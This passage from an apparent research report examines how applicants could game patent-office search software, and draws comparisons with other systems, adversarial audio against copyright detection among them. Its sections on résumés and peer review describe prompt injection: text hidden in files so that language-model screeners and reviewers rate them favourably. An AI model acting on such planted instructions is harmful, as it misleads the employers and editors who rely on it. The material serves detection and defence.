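The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (80 percent power). For a difference between 12 percent and 24 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.1056 + 0.1824) / 0.0144, or 157. A slightly more exact formula gives 160.

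| Share who find it in one group | Share in the other group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 36% | 46 |
| 12% | 24% | 157 |
| 12% | 18% | 552 |
| 60% | 70% | 353 |

The 2020 experiment had about 55 people for each combination of tool and advice. If the rate in one group was 12 percent, the rate in another had to be about 34 percent for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, so its uncertain result for the tool is not surprising.

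Testing whether expertise protects against altered wording takes a larger sample, because it means comparing two differences. Suppose altered wording cuts outsiders' success rate from 24 to 12 percent but leaves experts at 36 percent. Detecting this contrast would take about 408 searches in each of the four combinations of wording and expertise, or 1,632 in total. If each examiner did one search, the test would need nearly a fifth of all USPTO examiners.

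However, each examiner can do several searches. If each one searches four different applications, two in plain wording and two in altered wording, about 408 examiners are enough. The number needed may be a little lower, because comparing each examiner's results on the two kinds of wording removes some of the variation between examiners. No one should see both versions of the same application, because they would remember what they found in the first search.

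At two hours per search, the experiment would take about 3,260 hours, roughly the time the office spends examining 160 applications. An office that receives more than half a million applications a year could spare that time. The sample would be large enough to estimate how much experts help on average across both tools. Showing that they help more with one tool than with the other would need several times as many searches.

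### More recent studies of experts and AI

No one appears to have repeated the 2020 experiment with working examiners or with a vector search tool. The most similar recent design is a pilot study in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (2025), in which experts picked out the eligible papers from a list of candidates. One group got the list in random order, and the other got it ranked by an AI system, with the system's scores and its reasons for each part of the assessment.

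A patent office could copy this design to test whether examiners recognise a decisive reference more often when software explains why it may matter. The design can't measure retrieval failures, because both groups start from the same list. It also changes both the order of the papers and the explanations, so adding a third group with a ranked list and no explanations would help separate their effects.

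Patent data also offer some support for combining people with software. In *How Can Innovation Screening Be Improved?*, Zheng (2025) used USPTO records to estimate that adding machine learning to human expertise could increase citations from later patents by up to 26 percent. Such citations are a rough sign of an invention's importance. Zheng also found that examiners who wrongly accept more applications tend to grant patents that expire early.

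That work is about which applications deserve a patent, not about finding the document that would rule one out. The 26 percent is an upper figure, and it comes from records made when applicants had no reason to write for the model. If an office used such predictions and they depended on the application's text, applicants would have another model to game.

The National Law Review reports that some examiners question the quality of the references Similarity Search finds. Examiners now have to keep Similarity Search records. A researcher could use these to update the analysis of 11,050 searches, and check whether experienced examiners adjust the query more and whether their adjustments bring up the reference used in the rejection.

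### Expert review and examiners' time

Expertise has limits even when reviewers have plenty of time. *The Patent Examiner Sweepstakes* compares how readily different examiners reject applications. As examiners gain experience, they vary less in their rejections for lack of novelty but more in their rejections for obviousness. A senior reviewer may therefore be a good safeguard when a single earlier patent shows the whole invention, but when the case depends on combining two documents, the result may depend on which senior reviewer gets it.

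The same study finds that stricter examiners are more often right. Part of the evidence is a comparison with the European Patent Office's decisions on related applications. That comparison could miss successful gaming, because the same odd wording may have misled the search in both offices.

Examiners' limited time is the more obvious obstacle. GAO (2025) held focus groups with nearly 50 examiners, who said they prioritize the number of applications they finish over the quality of their reviews. GAO had found the same emphasis in 2016. The USPTO disagreed, according to MLex's *USPTO responds to GAO report, says pendency comes with trade-offs* (2025). It said that its own data show examiners have enough time, and that it has to trade some quality for speed to keep waiting times down.

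Legal scholars have long argued about whether giving examiners more hours would be worth the money. Meurer says examiners spent less time on a patent than he expects students to spend on a research memo. He recounts that Mark Lemley nonetheless opposed a large investment in more hours, defending "rational ignorance" at the patent office. Few patents ever matter commercially, so it may be cheaper to scrutinise those few when someone disputes them.

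Gaming weakens this argument. If misses were random, most would fall on patents that nobody uses. Deliberate misses should instead be concentrated among valuable patents, which do the most harm when wrongly granted. Rai suggests that even a small extra investment in prior-art search could pay for itself. IPWatchdog's *Artificial Intelligence Will Help to Solve the USPTO’s Patent Quality Problem* (2019) discusses a much larger investment, Frakes and Wasserman's proposal to double the number of examiners. The article argues for using AI but concedes that people can game AI too.

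Giving examiners more time may also encourage more evasion. *The Benefit of the Doubt* presents an economic model in which the applicant knows how good the idea is and can make the application harder to understand. If the examiner finds nothing conclusive, granting the patent may be right or wrong. In the model, applicants obfuscate more when examiners are lenient, and an analysis of real data supports this. Extra resources for examination don't prevent obfuscation and can increase it.

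For example, suppose extra hours cut the chance of a miss from 30 to 15 percent for a plainly worded application, but only from 40 to 35 percent for one with coined words. The advantage of coined words then doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points. For the useful patent in the earlier example, worth $500,000, the gain from gaming rises from $44,000 to $90,000. The extra hours can still be worthwhile, even if more applicants start to game the search, because the office misses fewer references for both kinds of application.

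Sending only some applications to an expert would take the least staff time. One hour of advice on each of the roughly 527,000 applications filed in a year would take about 310 full-time staff, at 1,700 working hours each. Suppose 5 percent of applications have a decisive reference in very different words, and advice finds 12 percent of those references, as it did among the students. Advising on every application would then take about 167 hours for each extra reference found. If the office could pick out a group in which half the applications had such a reference, it would take about 17 hours.

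Both figures depend on a rate from students working on one application. An extra hour of a colleague's time might help examiners less, because they already know much of what the advice told the students, or more, because they would know how to use the hour. An office can find out by giving the extra hour to a random half of the applications it flags and counting how often each half ends in a rejection based on a newly found document.

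## Compare with systems where gaming has been measured

None of the experiments on patent search found a real applicant gaming the software. In a few other fields, researchers have looked for gaming by people who had something to gain, and a patent office could use some of their methods.

Demonstrations of gaming are easy to confuse with field measurements of it. In a demonstration, researchers alter an input themselves and show that the system gets it wrong. This proves that someone could fool the system, but real users may never think of the trick or may not bother with it. In a field measurement, researchers examine what real users submitted. This can show how often users try to fool the system, but the researchers often can't tell whether the attempts worked because they don't know what the system decided.

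### Music that escapes copyright detection

YouTube's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with material that copyright owners have supplied. If it finds a match, the owner can control the video or earn money from it. *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2019) tested whether altering a song could prevent a match.

Detection systems usually compare fingerprints, which are compact summaries of a recording. One common kind lists the loudest frequencies at each moment. Two copies of a song share many of these even if one copy is noisy.

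Content ID's workings are secret, so the researchers built their own detector from the published method behind Shazam, a phone app that identifies songs. They then had a computer look for the change *δ* to a song *x* that made

*J*(*x* + *δ*, *x*)

as small as possible. Here *J* measures how closely the peaks of the altered song match those of the original. No point of the sound wave could move by more than a limit *ε*. A higher limit leaves more room to shift the peaks, but it also makes the change easier to hear.

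The researchers tried the altered songs on Content ID and on AudioTag, a free service that identifies music, using 30-second excerpts from a Stevie Wonder hit and a Kesha hit. Both systems recognised the originals and missed the altered versions. The table gives the size of the change that escaped detection, on a scale where the whole range of the sound wave is 1.

| System | Change aimed at the fingerprint | Random noise |
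|---|---|---|
| AudioTag | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Content ID | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Random noise is the control here, like the control version in a patent test. Both systems tolerated a lot of ordinary distortion but failed on much smaller changes aimed at what they measure, so testing them only with noise would have made them seem fairly robust.

The change that got past AudioTag was hard to hear, while the one that got past Content ID was quite noticeable. People could still recognise the song at once, but an uploader who wants an audience might not accept such a noticeable change.

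Two songs are too few to estimate how often such changes work, and the experiment has no data on real uploaders. The results apply to the systems as they were in 2019. Saadatpanah and colleagues notified the affected parties before publishing.

### Hidden text in job applications

Résumé-screening software extracts the text from each file and compares it with the job's requirements. An applicant can add text that the software extracts but a person looking at the page doesn't see. When the text is meant to steer a language model, security researchers call this prompt injection.

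*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched for hidden text in 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a company that makes recruiting software. About 83,000 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The rest came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

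The main detector looks for text that a person could hardly see on the page, then uses a language model to classify each passage as an attempt to influence the screening or a formatting accident. A second, slower detector compares an image of each page with the extracted text. The researchers ran both on 62,029 résumés and checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as manipulation |
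|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Main detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

In the full collection, the main detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or just over 1 percent. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound, but some of the flags are false alarms, such as decorative text or the remains of a watermark. They estimate that 86 percent of these flags are correct, which would leave about 1,750 résumés, or 0.9 percent.

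The true figure could also be much higher, because finding nothing in 100 unflagged résumés is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3 percent. Three percent of 61,151 résumés is more than 1,800, over twice as many as the two detectors correctly found in that group.

More than 90 percent of the flagged résumés contained only hidden keywords, such as lists of skills or lines copied from the job advertisement, with no instruction to the software. General-purpose detectors, most of which look for instructions, did badly on them. In a test on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had confirmed hidden text, one detector found seven of the 100 and another found five. A third found 87 but flagged more than 9,000 résumés in all. A patent office that bought such a detector would be unlikely to catch a "frigorotor", because that isn't an instruction either.

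The practice has not grown steadily. In the résumés from tracking systems, the share with hidden text stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 percent from late 2019 to late 2023, rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024, and fell to 0.67 percent in the second half of 2025. In the other collection, the share fell from around 1.5 percent to about 1.0 percent. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, and *ResumeShield* (2026), a later paper on defending résumé screening, repeats this claim. The number of résumés with hidden text did keep rising in hireEZ's matching product, because total applications grew.

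Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before screening with language models became common. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the 2024 peak, and that applicants then became more cautious as employers learned of the practice. Some applicants may also have found ways of hiding text that the detector misses.

The data don't include hiring decisions, so they can't show whether the hidden text got anyone an interview. The researchers also chose not to test the hidden text on live systems. *ResumeShield* cites controlled experiments in which adding self-promotion improved a résumé's ranking when the candidates were similar in quality and few of them did it. The advantage collapsed once the practice was widespread, because job applicants compete for the same places.

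Patent applicants don't face this limit. An office can grant two patents that both use invented words, so one applicant's trick doesn't cancel out another's.

HireEZ has added both detectors to its production systems. The main one costs about $0.0001 per résumé and the second about $0.0134. Patent applications are much longer, but a similar check for hidden text should still be cheap, and it could be worth running now that the USPTO uses a language model to summarise applications for examiners.

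### Hidden instructions in papers under review

Journals and conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers, and some reviewers now have a language model read the paper for them. An author can hide an instruction to the model in the file, asking for a favourable review. As with résumés, the software reads text that a person doesn't see.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 manuscripts with such instructions in July 2025, one more than the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* had first reported. All were on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The hidden text ranged from a simple request for praise to a detailed framework for the evaluation. A Google Scholar search that month found no such text in published, peer-reviewed papers.

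The 18 manuscripts show that some authors try this, but they are weak evidence of how many do. The search relied on telltale phrases, so it would miss authors who worded the request differently. It would also miss authors who put the instruction only in the copy sent to reviewers. Finding an instruction in a posted manuscript also doesn't prove that any AI reviewer read it.

Demonstrations suggest that such instructions can work. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper about AI-written peer reviews, describes an experiment with 26 papers rejected by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Carefully written hidden prompts reliably changed the tone of reviews by four commercial language models. The paper also describes a study in which Keuper had several models review clean and altered versions of 1,000 papers from ICLR 2024. The clean versions are essential because a model may praise a weak paper even without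 a hidden prompt.

Publishers have responded in different ways. Elsevier prohibits the use of AI in peer review, while Springer Nature permits limited use if the reviewer discloses it. A ban protects against hidden instructions only if reviewers obey it. Researchers have also proposed PhantomLint, a tool that reads the page as an image and looks for mismatches with the text in the file, much like hireEZ's second detector.

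### Company reports written for machine readers

Public companies in the United States file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. Investors use software to judge the tone of these reports, and for a long time much of this software counted negative words. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and the list became a leading standard for such software. A company that knew the list could make its report look more positive by avoiding those words.

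In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested whether companies did so, using 324,607 reports filed from 2004 to 2016. They estimated how much machine readership each company could expect by counting machine downloads of its recent reports. They treated an internet address as a machine if it downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in a day. Five of the ten heaviest downloaders were well-known quantitative hedge funds, which trade largely by algorithm.

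The researchers compared the change in wording at companies with many machine readers with the change at companies with few. Suppose listed words fell from 170 to 150 per 10,000 at the first group and from 160 to 150 at the second. These numbers are invented. Whatever affected all companies equally, such as a recovering economy, would account for a fall of ten, so machine readers might account for the other ten:

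(170 − 150) − (160 − 150) = 10.

Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. In the real data, the average report had 163 listed words per 10,000. After 2011, for every roughly sixfold increase in machine downloads, companies used 9 to 11 fewer listed words per 10,000 than the earlier pattern would predict. Before 2011, companies with many machine readers and those with few followed similar trends.

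To check whether companies with many machine readers simply had less bad news after the financial crisis, Cao and colleagues also counted negative words from an older Harvard dictionary for general English. These words did not decline in the same way, and in one version of the analysis they became more common, perhaps because writers used them as substitutes.

That check is weaker than it looks because Loughran and McDonald found that almost three quarters of the negative words in the Harvard dictionary, such as "liability", are not usually negative in finance. Better business news could therefore reduce the use of words on the newer list while barely affecting the use of those on the older one. A more direct check accounted for financial restatements, restructurings and forced CEO departures, and the result held.

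The pattern also fits what companies stood to gain or lose. Those that needed to raise money cut the listed words more, while those at high risk of lawsuits cut them less. The formula for a patent applicant's gain similarly implies more gaming where applicants have more to gain and less where they would lose more if caught.

Cao and colleagues also studied the 2018 release of BERT, a Google language model that analyzes whole sentences. After the release, companies whose shareholders were better equipped to use AI reduced the share of sentences that a version of BERT would classify as negative. This result depends on a single year after the release, because the data end in 2019 and exclude 2018.

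Averages can't show why a particular company changed its wording. For evidence of intent, Cao and colleagues cite Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the hedge fund company Man Group, who had coaching to avoid words that algorithms might pick up. Cooley's *10 AI-Friendly Drafting Pointers for Earnings Release Drafters* shows that law firms now give advice on writing for software, but much of that advice is harmless, such as using precise growth figures and clean formatting, which also help human readers.

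Replacing "restatement" with a milder word is gaming if the accounts still contain the same error. The measured effect could also include honest editing by companies that had never thought about how readers would take their wording.

Investors have since moved to software that is harder to game with a word list. *How AI is changing earnings call analysis—and stock picks* (Estrada, 2025) reports that investors increasingly use generative AI to review companies' calls with analysts. Cao and colleagues found that the listed words became less useful for predicting share returns after 2011. Gaming could explain this, but many such signals weaken after publication because other investors start trading on them.

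### What each case establishes

| System | Can researchers fool it? | Do people with something to gain try? |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright detection | Yes, with two songs on two services | No data |
| Résumé screening | Yes, in controlled experiments | Yes, in about 1% of 196,682 résumés |
| AI-assisted paper review | Yes, with 26 rejected papers and four models | Yes, in at least 18 manuscripts |
| Word counts in company reports | Yes, since avoiding a listed word lowers the count | Probably, judging by a fall of about 5% in listed words |
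| Patent search | Partly, with short reworded questions | Not measured |

None of these studies showed that a real attempt changed a decision. The résumé data come closest to making such a test possible, because an employer could run each flagged résumé through its software with and without the hidden text and compare the results.

The right-hand column also contains different kinds of evidence. A hidden passage in a résumé proves an attempt once someone finds it, and a reviewer can usually tell what it was for. A company report has nothing hidden in it, and the gaming shows up only as a difference between large groups. Patent applications are like company reports in this respect. The examiner can already see the word "carriage", so comparing the page with the extracted text won't reveal anything.

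To copy the company-report design, a researcher would need a date on which applicants learned what the software reads, a group with less reason to respond, and a set of words that should not change. The date could be October 2025, when the USPTO made Similarity Search mandatory. The applicants' brochures and manuals could serve as the comparison text, because the tool doesn't read them.

The less affected group is harder to find because the rule covers every ordinary application. Some art units reportedly required the tool earlier than others, but applicants may not have known which ones. The office also generally publishes applications 18 months after filing, so most of those filed since the rule are not yet public.

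### How quickly applicants learn what works

Someone trying to fool a music service can upload a song, see whether it is recognised, and try again with a larger change. The same file will normally get the same result, so one attempt is informative. A company can count the listed words in a draft before filing it, and Cao and colleagues mention reports that investor-relations departments test drafts on software. A researcher can test a hidden instruction for a scientific paper on a commercial chatbot.

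Job-seekers also get answers fairly quickly, but they can learn little from them. Suppose hidden keywords raised the chance of an interview from 10 to 15 percent. By the sample-size formula used earlier for search experiments, a job-seeker would need about 680 applications with the keywords and 680 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Most people who hide keywords probably rely on advice from others, because they can't learn from their own results whether it works.

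Patent applicants are even worse off. They wait years for a decision, and a grant may only mean that the invention deserved a patent. Hardly any company could run the experiment needed to detect the ten-point effect of coined words assumed earlier. It would take about 350 applications with such words and 350 without, and the applicant would already have to know of a decisive reference for each one.

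Slow decisions don't stop applicants from rehearsing, though. An applicant who has the old patent on the revolving drum can compare it with their own draft in any vector model and see whether rewording the draft lowers the similarity. The music experiment shows that this can work against a secret system, since the researchers prepared the songs on a detector they had built themselves. Nobody appears to have tested whether wording that fools one patent search tool also fools another. If it does, the long wait for a decision gives an office little protection.

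### Whether anyone can check the answer

A person can listen to an altered song and immediately tell that Content ID was wrong. Copyright owners have a reason to check, because they lose money when the system misses a copy.

Results take longer to observe in hiring. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) studies a large company that let an algorithm randomly overrule its human screeners on which software engineers to interview. Candidates picked only by the algorithm were 14 percent more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than those picked by both. They were also more productive once hired. Because the algorithm overruled the screeners at random, the study had interview results for people the screeners would have rejected.

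Cowgill's model assumes that candidates do not act strategically, so the experiment doesn't measure gaming. An employer could adapt it by taking candidates whom the software scored equally and comparing the interview results of those who used hidden keywords with the results of those who didn't. If the candidates who used hidden keywords failed more often, the keywords probably inflated their scores.

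Cao, Liang and Moon, in *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions*, argue that machine readers could reduce managers' freedom to slant financial statements, which are easier to verify than tone. The same software could therefore encourage companies to game the tone of their reports but discourage them from gaming the financial statements. Patent software might have a similar effect if it compared an application with the applicant's earlier ones and showed the examiner that the applicant now calls last year's "rotating drum" a "frigorotor".

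A patent decision can be only partly checked, because a search that finds no decisive reference may have missed one. Unlike the owner of a copied song, the inventor of the old drum has little reason to look for the error, especially if the inventor's own patent has expired.

An office could get a better answer by choosing granted patents at random and paying experts to search for prior art much more thoroughly than an examiner can. These searches would serve the same purpose as the random interviews in Cowgill's experiment. They would also find some references that the original search missed because of how applicants worded their applications. The sample should give extra weight to valuable patents, where applicants gain most from gaming.

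## Repair the software and set rules that expect a response

A patent office can fix some weaknesses in its search software by changing a setting, but others need new tools or a retrained model. Applicants will adapt to whatever the office does, so it also needs rules that still work after they have adapted. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules for people who change their inputs once they learn the rule.

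### Text repairs, cheapest first

| Repair | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Treat hyphenated, split and joined forms alike | Rebuilding the index | Any word that isn't just a respelling |
| Add synonyms | Staff time in every field, year after year | Words that applicants invent after the last update |
| Search from the description and drawings as well as the claims | More computing, and a new tool for drawings | Thin descriptions, and inventions that are hard to draw |
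| Combine several search methods | Maintaining every method | References that every method ranks low |

Searching for both the split and the joined form of a hyphenated word, as described earlier, works best if the index also keeps the original form. If the software only splits "2-propanol" into "2" and "propanol", a search for 2-propanol will also return patents on 1-propanol, a different alcohol, because almost every patent contains the number 2. Giving exact matches a higher score puts the patents that mention 2-propanol first.

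Synonym lists need constant work, but the office can avoid some of it by using the applicant's own definitions. The examiner, or a program, finds the sentence that defines "frigorotor" and searches again with "rotating container that holds a cooling medium" in place of the word. This works on the first day the word appears, and it also works for a redefined word such as "carriage", where a general synonym list would make the search worse.

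An applicant could write a misleading definition, but courts apply a clear definition when they decide what a patent covers. Someone who defined an ice-cream maker's drum as a wheeled vehicle would get a patent on an ice-cream maker with a wheeled vehicle in it. A false definition therefore hurts the applicant much more than a misleading name does. If the application doesn't define the word, the examiner has to work out a definition from the rest of the text.

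Similarity Search already uses the description as well as the claims. Because many models cut off long text, an office should check that the software processes the whole description. If it doesn't, the software can divide the description into passages, search with each one, and keep the best score for each document it finds. Some passages will be about side issues, so the examiner should be able to see which passage produced a match.

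Drawings are harder to disguise than text. If an applicant calls a drum something else, the drawing still shows a drum, and US rules require the drawings to show every claimed feature. But the USPTO was still asking vendors about image search for ordinary patents in May 2026, so adding image search will take longer than the other repairs.

The last repair is to run word matching and vector search side by side, because they have different weaknesses. Reciprocal rank fusion, a common way to merge two lists, scores each document by adding 1/(60 + rank) from each list. Suppose a coined word pushes the decisive reference down to 400th in word matching, while vector search still ranks it 3rd. Its score is 1/460 + 1/63, or 0.0180. A document that is 50th on both lists scores 2/110, or 0.0182, and ranks above it.

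Merging the two lists can therefore push a reference that only one method found too far down for examiners to see. If examiners read 50 results, the office could instead show them the first 25 from each list. They would then see any reference that either method ranked in its top 25, but they would miss those ranked between 26th and 50th on both lists.

After each repair, the office should repeat the rewriting test on plain applications as well as altered ones. Suppose a repair raises recall from 60 to 68 percent on altered applications but lowers it from 70 to 69 percent on plain ones. The repaired software finds more references overall only if more than a ninth of applications are altered.

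### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the vector model itself. For a patent search tool, it could work like this:

1. Take an application with a known decisive reference, and find an irrelevant document that resembles it.
2. Write several altered versions of the application, and check that the claims still cover the same thing.
3. Run every version through the current model and pick the one on which it does worst.
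4. Adjust the model's internal numbers slightly, so that this version moves closer to the decisive reference and further from the irrelevant document.
5. Repeat with thousands of applications, choosing the worst version afresh each time, because the adjusted model will have different weaknesses.

The developers need a number that tells them how badly the model does on each version. One choice is

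loss = max(0, 0.10 − (*s*₁ − *s*₂)),

where *s*₁ is the application's similarity to the decisive reference and *s*₂ its similarity to the irrelevant document. The loss is zero once the right document leads by at least 0.10. In the earlier example with two-number vectors, the lead was 0.14 with plain wording and 0.02 with "frigorotor". The plain version therefore has a loss of zero and the altered one a loss of 0.08, so step 4 works on the altered one. Over the whole collection, the training looks for the model with the lowest average of

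max over *r* in *R* of loss(*r*(*x*)),

where *x* is an application, *r*(*x*) is an altered version of it, and *R* is the set of changes the developers thought to include.

The training gives no assurance about changes outside *R*. If *R* contains hyphens, misspellings and coined words, the model may learn to rely on the surrounding text whenever a string of letters is unfamiliar. That doesn't help with "carriage", which is an ordinary word. The developers also have to choose *R* before the next applicant chooses a wording, which is the difficulty Choudhury and colleagues pointed out.

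Developers can test how far the training generalizes by leaving one kind of change out of it. For example, if they train only on coined words and recall also improves on redefined words, the model has learned something more general. They should also include honest applications that name a new material or part in the training data, because a model that learns to discount every unfamiliar word may ignore the one that matters most in a real invention.

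Ordinary extra training is no substitute. In Venugopal and colleagues' tests, rewording lowered vector models' scores by about the same share whether or not the models had received this training.

### How applicants respond to a known rule

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe gaming as a game with two moves. An institution first publishes a classifier *f*. An applicant whose true features are *x* then submits whichever version *y* gives the highest value of

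*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*),

where *f*(*y*) is what the decision is worth to the applicant and *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of turning *x* into *y*. The institution succeeds when its decision about *y* matches the right decision about *x*. Because it moves first, it has to work out how applicants will respond to each rule it could choose.

In their opening example, a school learns that the number of books in a child's home predicts success. If the school admits children on that basis, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody will read.

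For a patent example, suppose software gives each application a novelty score from 0 to 1, and an application deserves to pass if its true score is at least 0.6. A pass is worth 1 to the applicant, and each 0.1 added to the score by gaming costs the applicant 0.5. An applicant who adds 0.2 breaks even, so nobody will add more. Assume that applicants who would break even go ahead. The patent office can set the threshold at 0.6, or raise it to 0.8 to allow for the gaming.

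| True score | Right decision | Threshold of 0.6 | Threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Fail | Fails | Fails |
| 0.5 | Fail | Passes by adding 0.1, at a cost of 0.5 | Fails, because adding 0.3 would cost 1.5 |
| 0.7 | Pass | Passes | Passes only by adding 0.1, at a cost of 0.5 |
| 0.9 | Pass | Passes | Passes |

If all applicants game the screening whenever they gain from it, the higher threshold produces the right decision every time. But the applicant with a score of 0.7 now has to game the screening to get a patent the invention deserves, and an honest applicant with the same score fails.

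Whether the higher threshold helps depends on how many applicants game. Take 1,000 applicants with true scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, of whom a share *g* will game when it pays. At a threshold of 0.6, the 200 applicants between 0.4 and 0.6 can pass wrongly by gaming, and 200 × *g* of them do. At 0.8, none of them pass, but the 200 × (1 − *g*) deserving applicants between 0.6 and 0.8 who don't game fail. The higher threshold makes fewer mistakes only if *g* is more than half. About 1 percent of the job-seekers in Zhang and colleagues' résumé data hid text. At that rate, raising the threshold would prevent 2 wrong passes and cause 198 wrong rejections.

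If an office thinks a wrongly granted patent does nine times as much harm as a wrongly refused one, the higher threshold is better once more than 10 percent of applicants game the screening. That is still far above 1 percent, and nobody has measured what share of patent applicants do this.

### What a higher threshold costs deserving applicants

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden of a rule as the least that each deserving applicant must spend to pass, averaged over all deserving applicants. In the example, the burden is zero at a threshold of 0.6. At 0.8, half of the 400 deserving applicants must spend 0.5 on average and the other half nothing, so the burden is 0.25.

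They prove that this is unavoidable for a broad class of gaming costs, in which applicants spend more to look better and nothing to look worse. With such costs, any screening rule works like a threshold on how likely an applicant is to deserve a pass. The institution has to raise that threshold to make better decisions than it would by ignoring gaming, and every increase that changes its accuracy also increases the burden.

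Milli and colleagues argue that the best choice often lies between ignoring gaming and eliminating it. In the example, if everyone games, a threshold of 0.7 prevents half of the wrong passes. Its burden is 0.0625, a quarter of the burden at 0.8, because it affects half as many deserving applicants and each has half as far to go.

The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose inventors without attorneys pay twice as much for each 0.1 of false score. At a threshold of 0.8, their burden is 0.5 rather than 0.25, and those between 0.6 and 0.7 can't profitably reach the threshold. Milli and colleagues prove that disadvantaged groups can bear more of the burden and that the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate. They illustrate this with American credit scores.

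### Relying on what is hard to fake

An institution can change what the score depends on instead of raising the threshold. Hardt and colleagues tried this on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much a spammer would lose by changing each feature of a review. Removing a link to malware, for example, defeats the review's purpose. A classifier that took these losses into account outperformed a standard one, even when there was only a little gaming and the estimates were quite inaccurate.

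That test used existing data and simulated the gaming. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tried the idea on people who had money to gain, which they believe nobody had done before. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, but not the content of calls or messages. The design imitates lending apps that many Kenyans use, which base loan decisions on the same kind of data.

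The experiment ran in weekly rounds. In some weeks participants received a fixed payment, so the researchers could observe their normal behaviour. In other weeks the app paid them to change one randomly chosen habit, for example by offering 3 shillings for each text they sent, which showed how easily people could change each habit. In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners.

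In that final stage, the researchers randomly varied the rule and what participants knew about it. Some participants faced a standard rule, which used the habits that best predicted a participant's characteristic in normal weeks, and others faced a robust rule, which allowed for gaming. Some knew only which characteristic the app was predicting, while others saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn. In the study's online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) give an example of a disclosed formula: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. To limit learning, nobody who had seen the formula for a characteristic later faced a secret rule for it.

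The robust rule depends on a simple prediction. If a rule pays *β* for each unit of some behaviour, and changing that behaviour by *z* units costs *c* × *z*²/2, a person gains most by changing it by

*z* = *β* / *c*.

*c* was about 0.035 US cents for outgoing texts and 0.48 cents for outgoing calls, about 14 times as much. The standard rule for guessing income subtracted 0.395 cents per outgoing text, so the formula predicts that people will send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395 / 0.035). The robust rule subtracted only 0.107 cents, for which the formula predicts about 3 fewer. Both rules relied on calls to a similar extent.

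If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the rule could allow for it. Gaming does harm because some people can do it more easily than others. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th, so a low text count could mean either a high income or skill at gaming. The robust rule relies less on habits where these differences are large.

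The table shows how far the payments typically were from what each person should have received, averaged over all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

| | Secret formula | Disclosed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23 percent. Switching to the robust rule at the same time limited the rise to 9.3 percent, also measured against the secret standard rule. The robust rule's own error was about 11 percent higher when disclosed than when secret. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reported about 8 percent instead of 9.3 percent.

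When the formula was disclosed, the robust rule's advantage of $0.51 was unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.021). For income alone, the advantage was $0.19, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.495) and was based on fewer than 100 weekly observations for each rule. The two rules did about equally well when the formula was secret.

Even before anyone gamed the app, phone habits explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income, and each rule used at most three habits. A patent search model uses thousands of numbers, and no applicant could read its formula off a screen. The experiment is good evidence that people game a rule they understand and that allowing for this in advance can help, but it is much weaker evidence of how much it would help in a patent office.

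Many companies instead wait for people to adapt, then retrain the model on the new behaviour. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, a standard rule retrained this way kept alternating between two bad versions, because each retraining corrected for the last round of gaming and prompted another. After people responded, its error was around 4,200 in one round and 1,500 in the next, compared with about 7 for the robust rule. In another simulation, based on data from the experiment, retraining performed almost as well as the robust rule after four rounds, then got worse.

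A survey may be a good enough way to estimate the costs of gaming, since an office can't easily pay attorneys to game its software for a few months to measure them. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to each payment. The guesses correlated only loosely with the measured costs (0.30). Yet in a simulation for income, a rule based on the guesses cut the error from $3.88 to $3.64, close to the $3.59 of a rule based on measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses made no difference.

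A patent office could similarly ask attorneys what they would charge to change each part of an application without changing what it covers. They would probably charge almost nothing to rename a component, much more to rewrite the description of how the components work together, and the most to change the definitions and drawings. A search tool built on this principle would give little weight to component names and more to the descriptions, definitions and drawings.

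### Rewarding real improvement

People sometimes satisfy a rule by doing what the institution wants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, use the example of a teacher who can see test and homework scores but not how students earned them. Studying raises both scores, while cheating on the test or copying homework answers from the internet raises only one.

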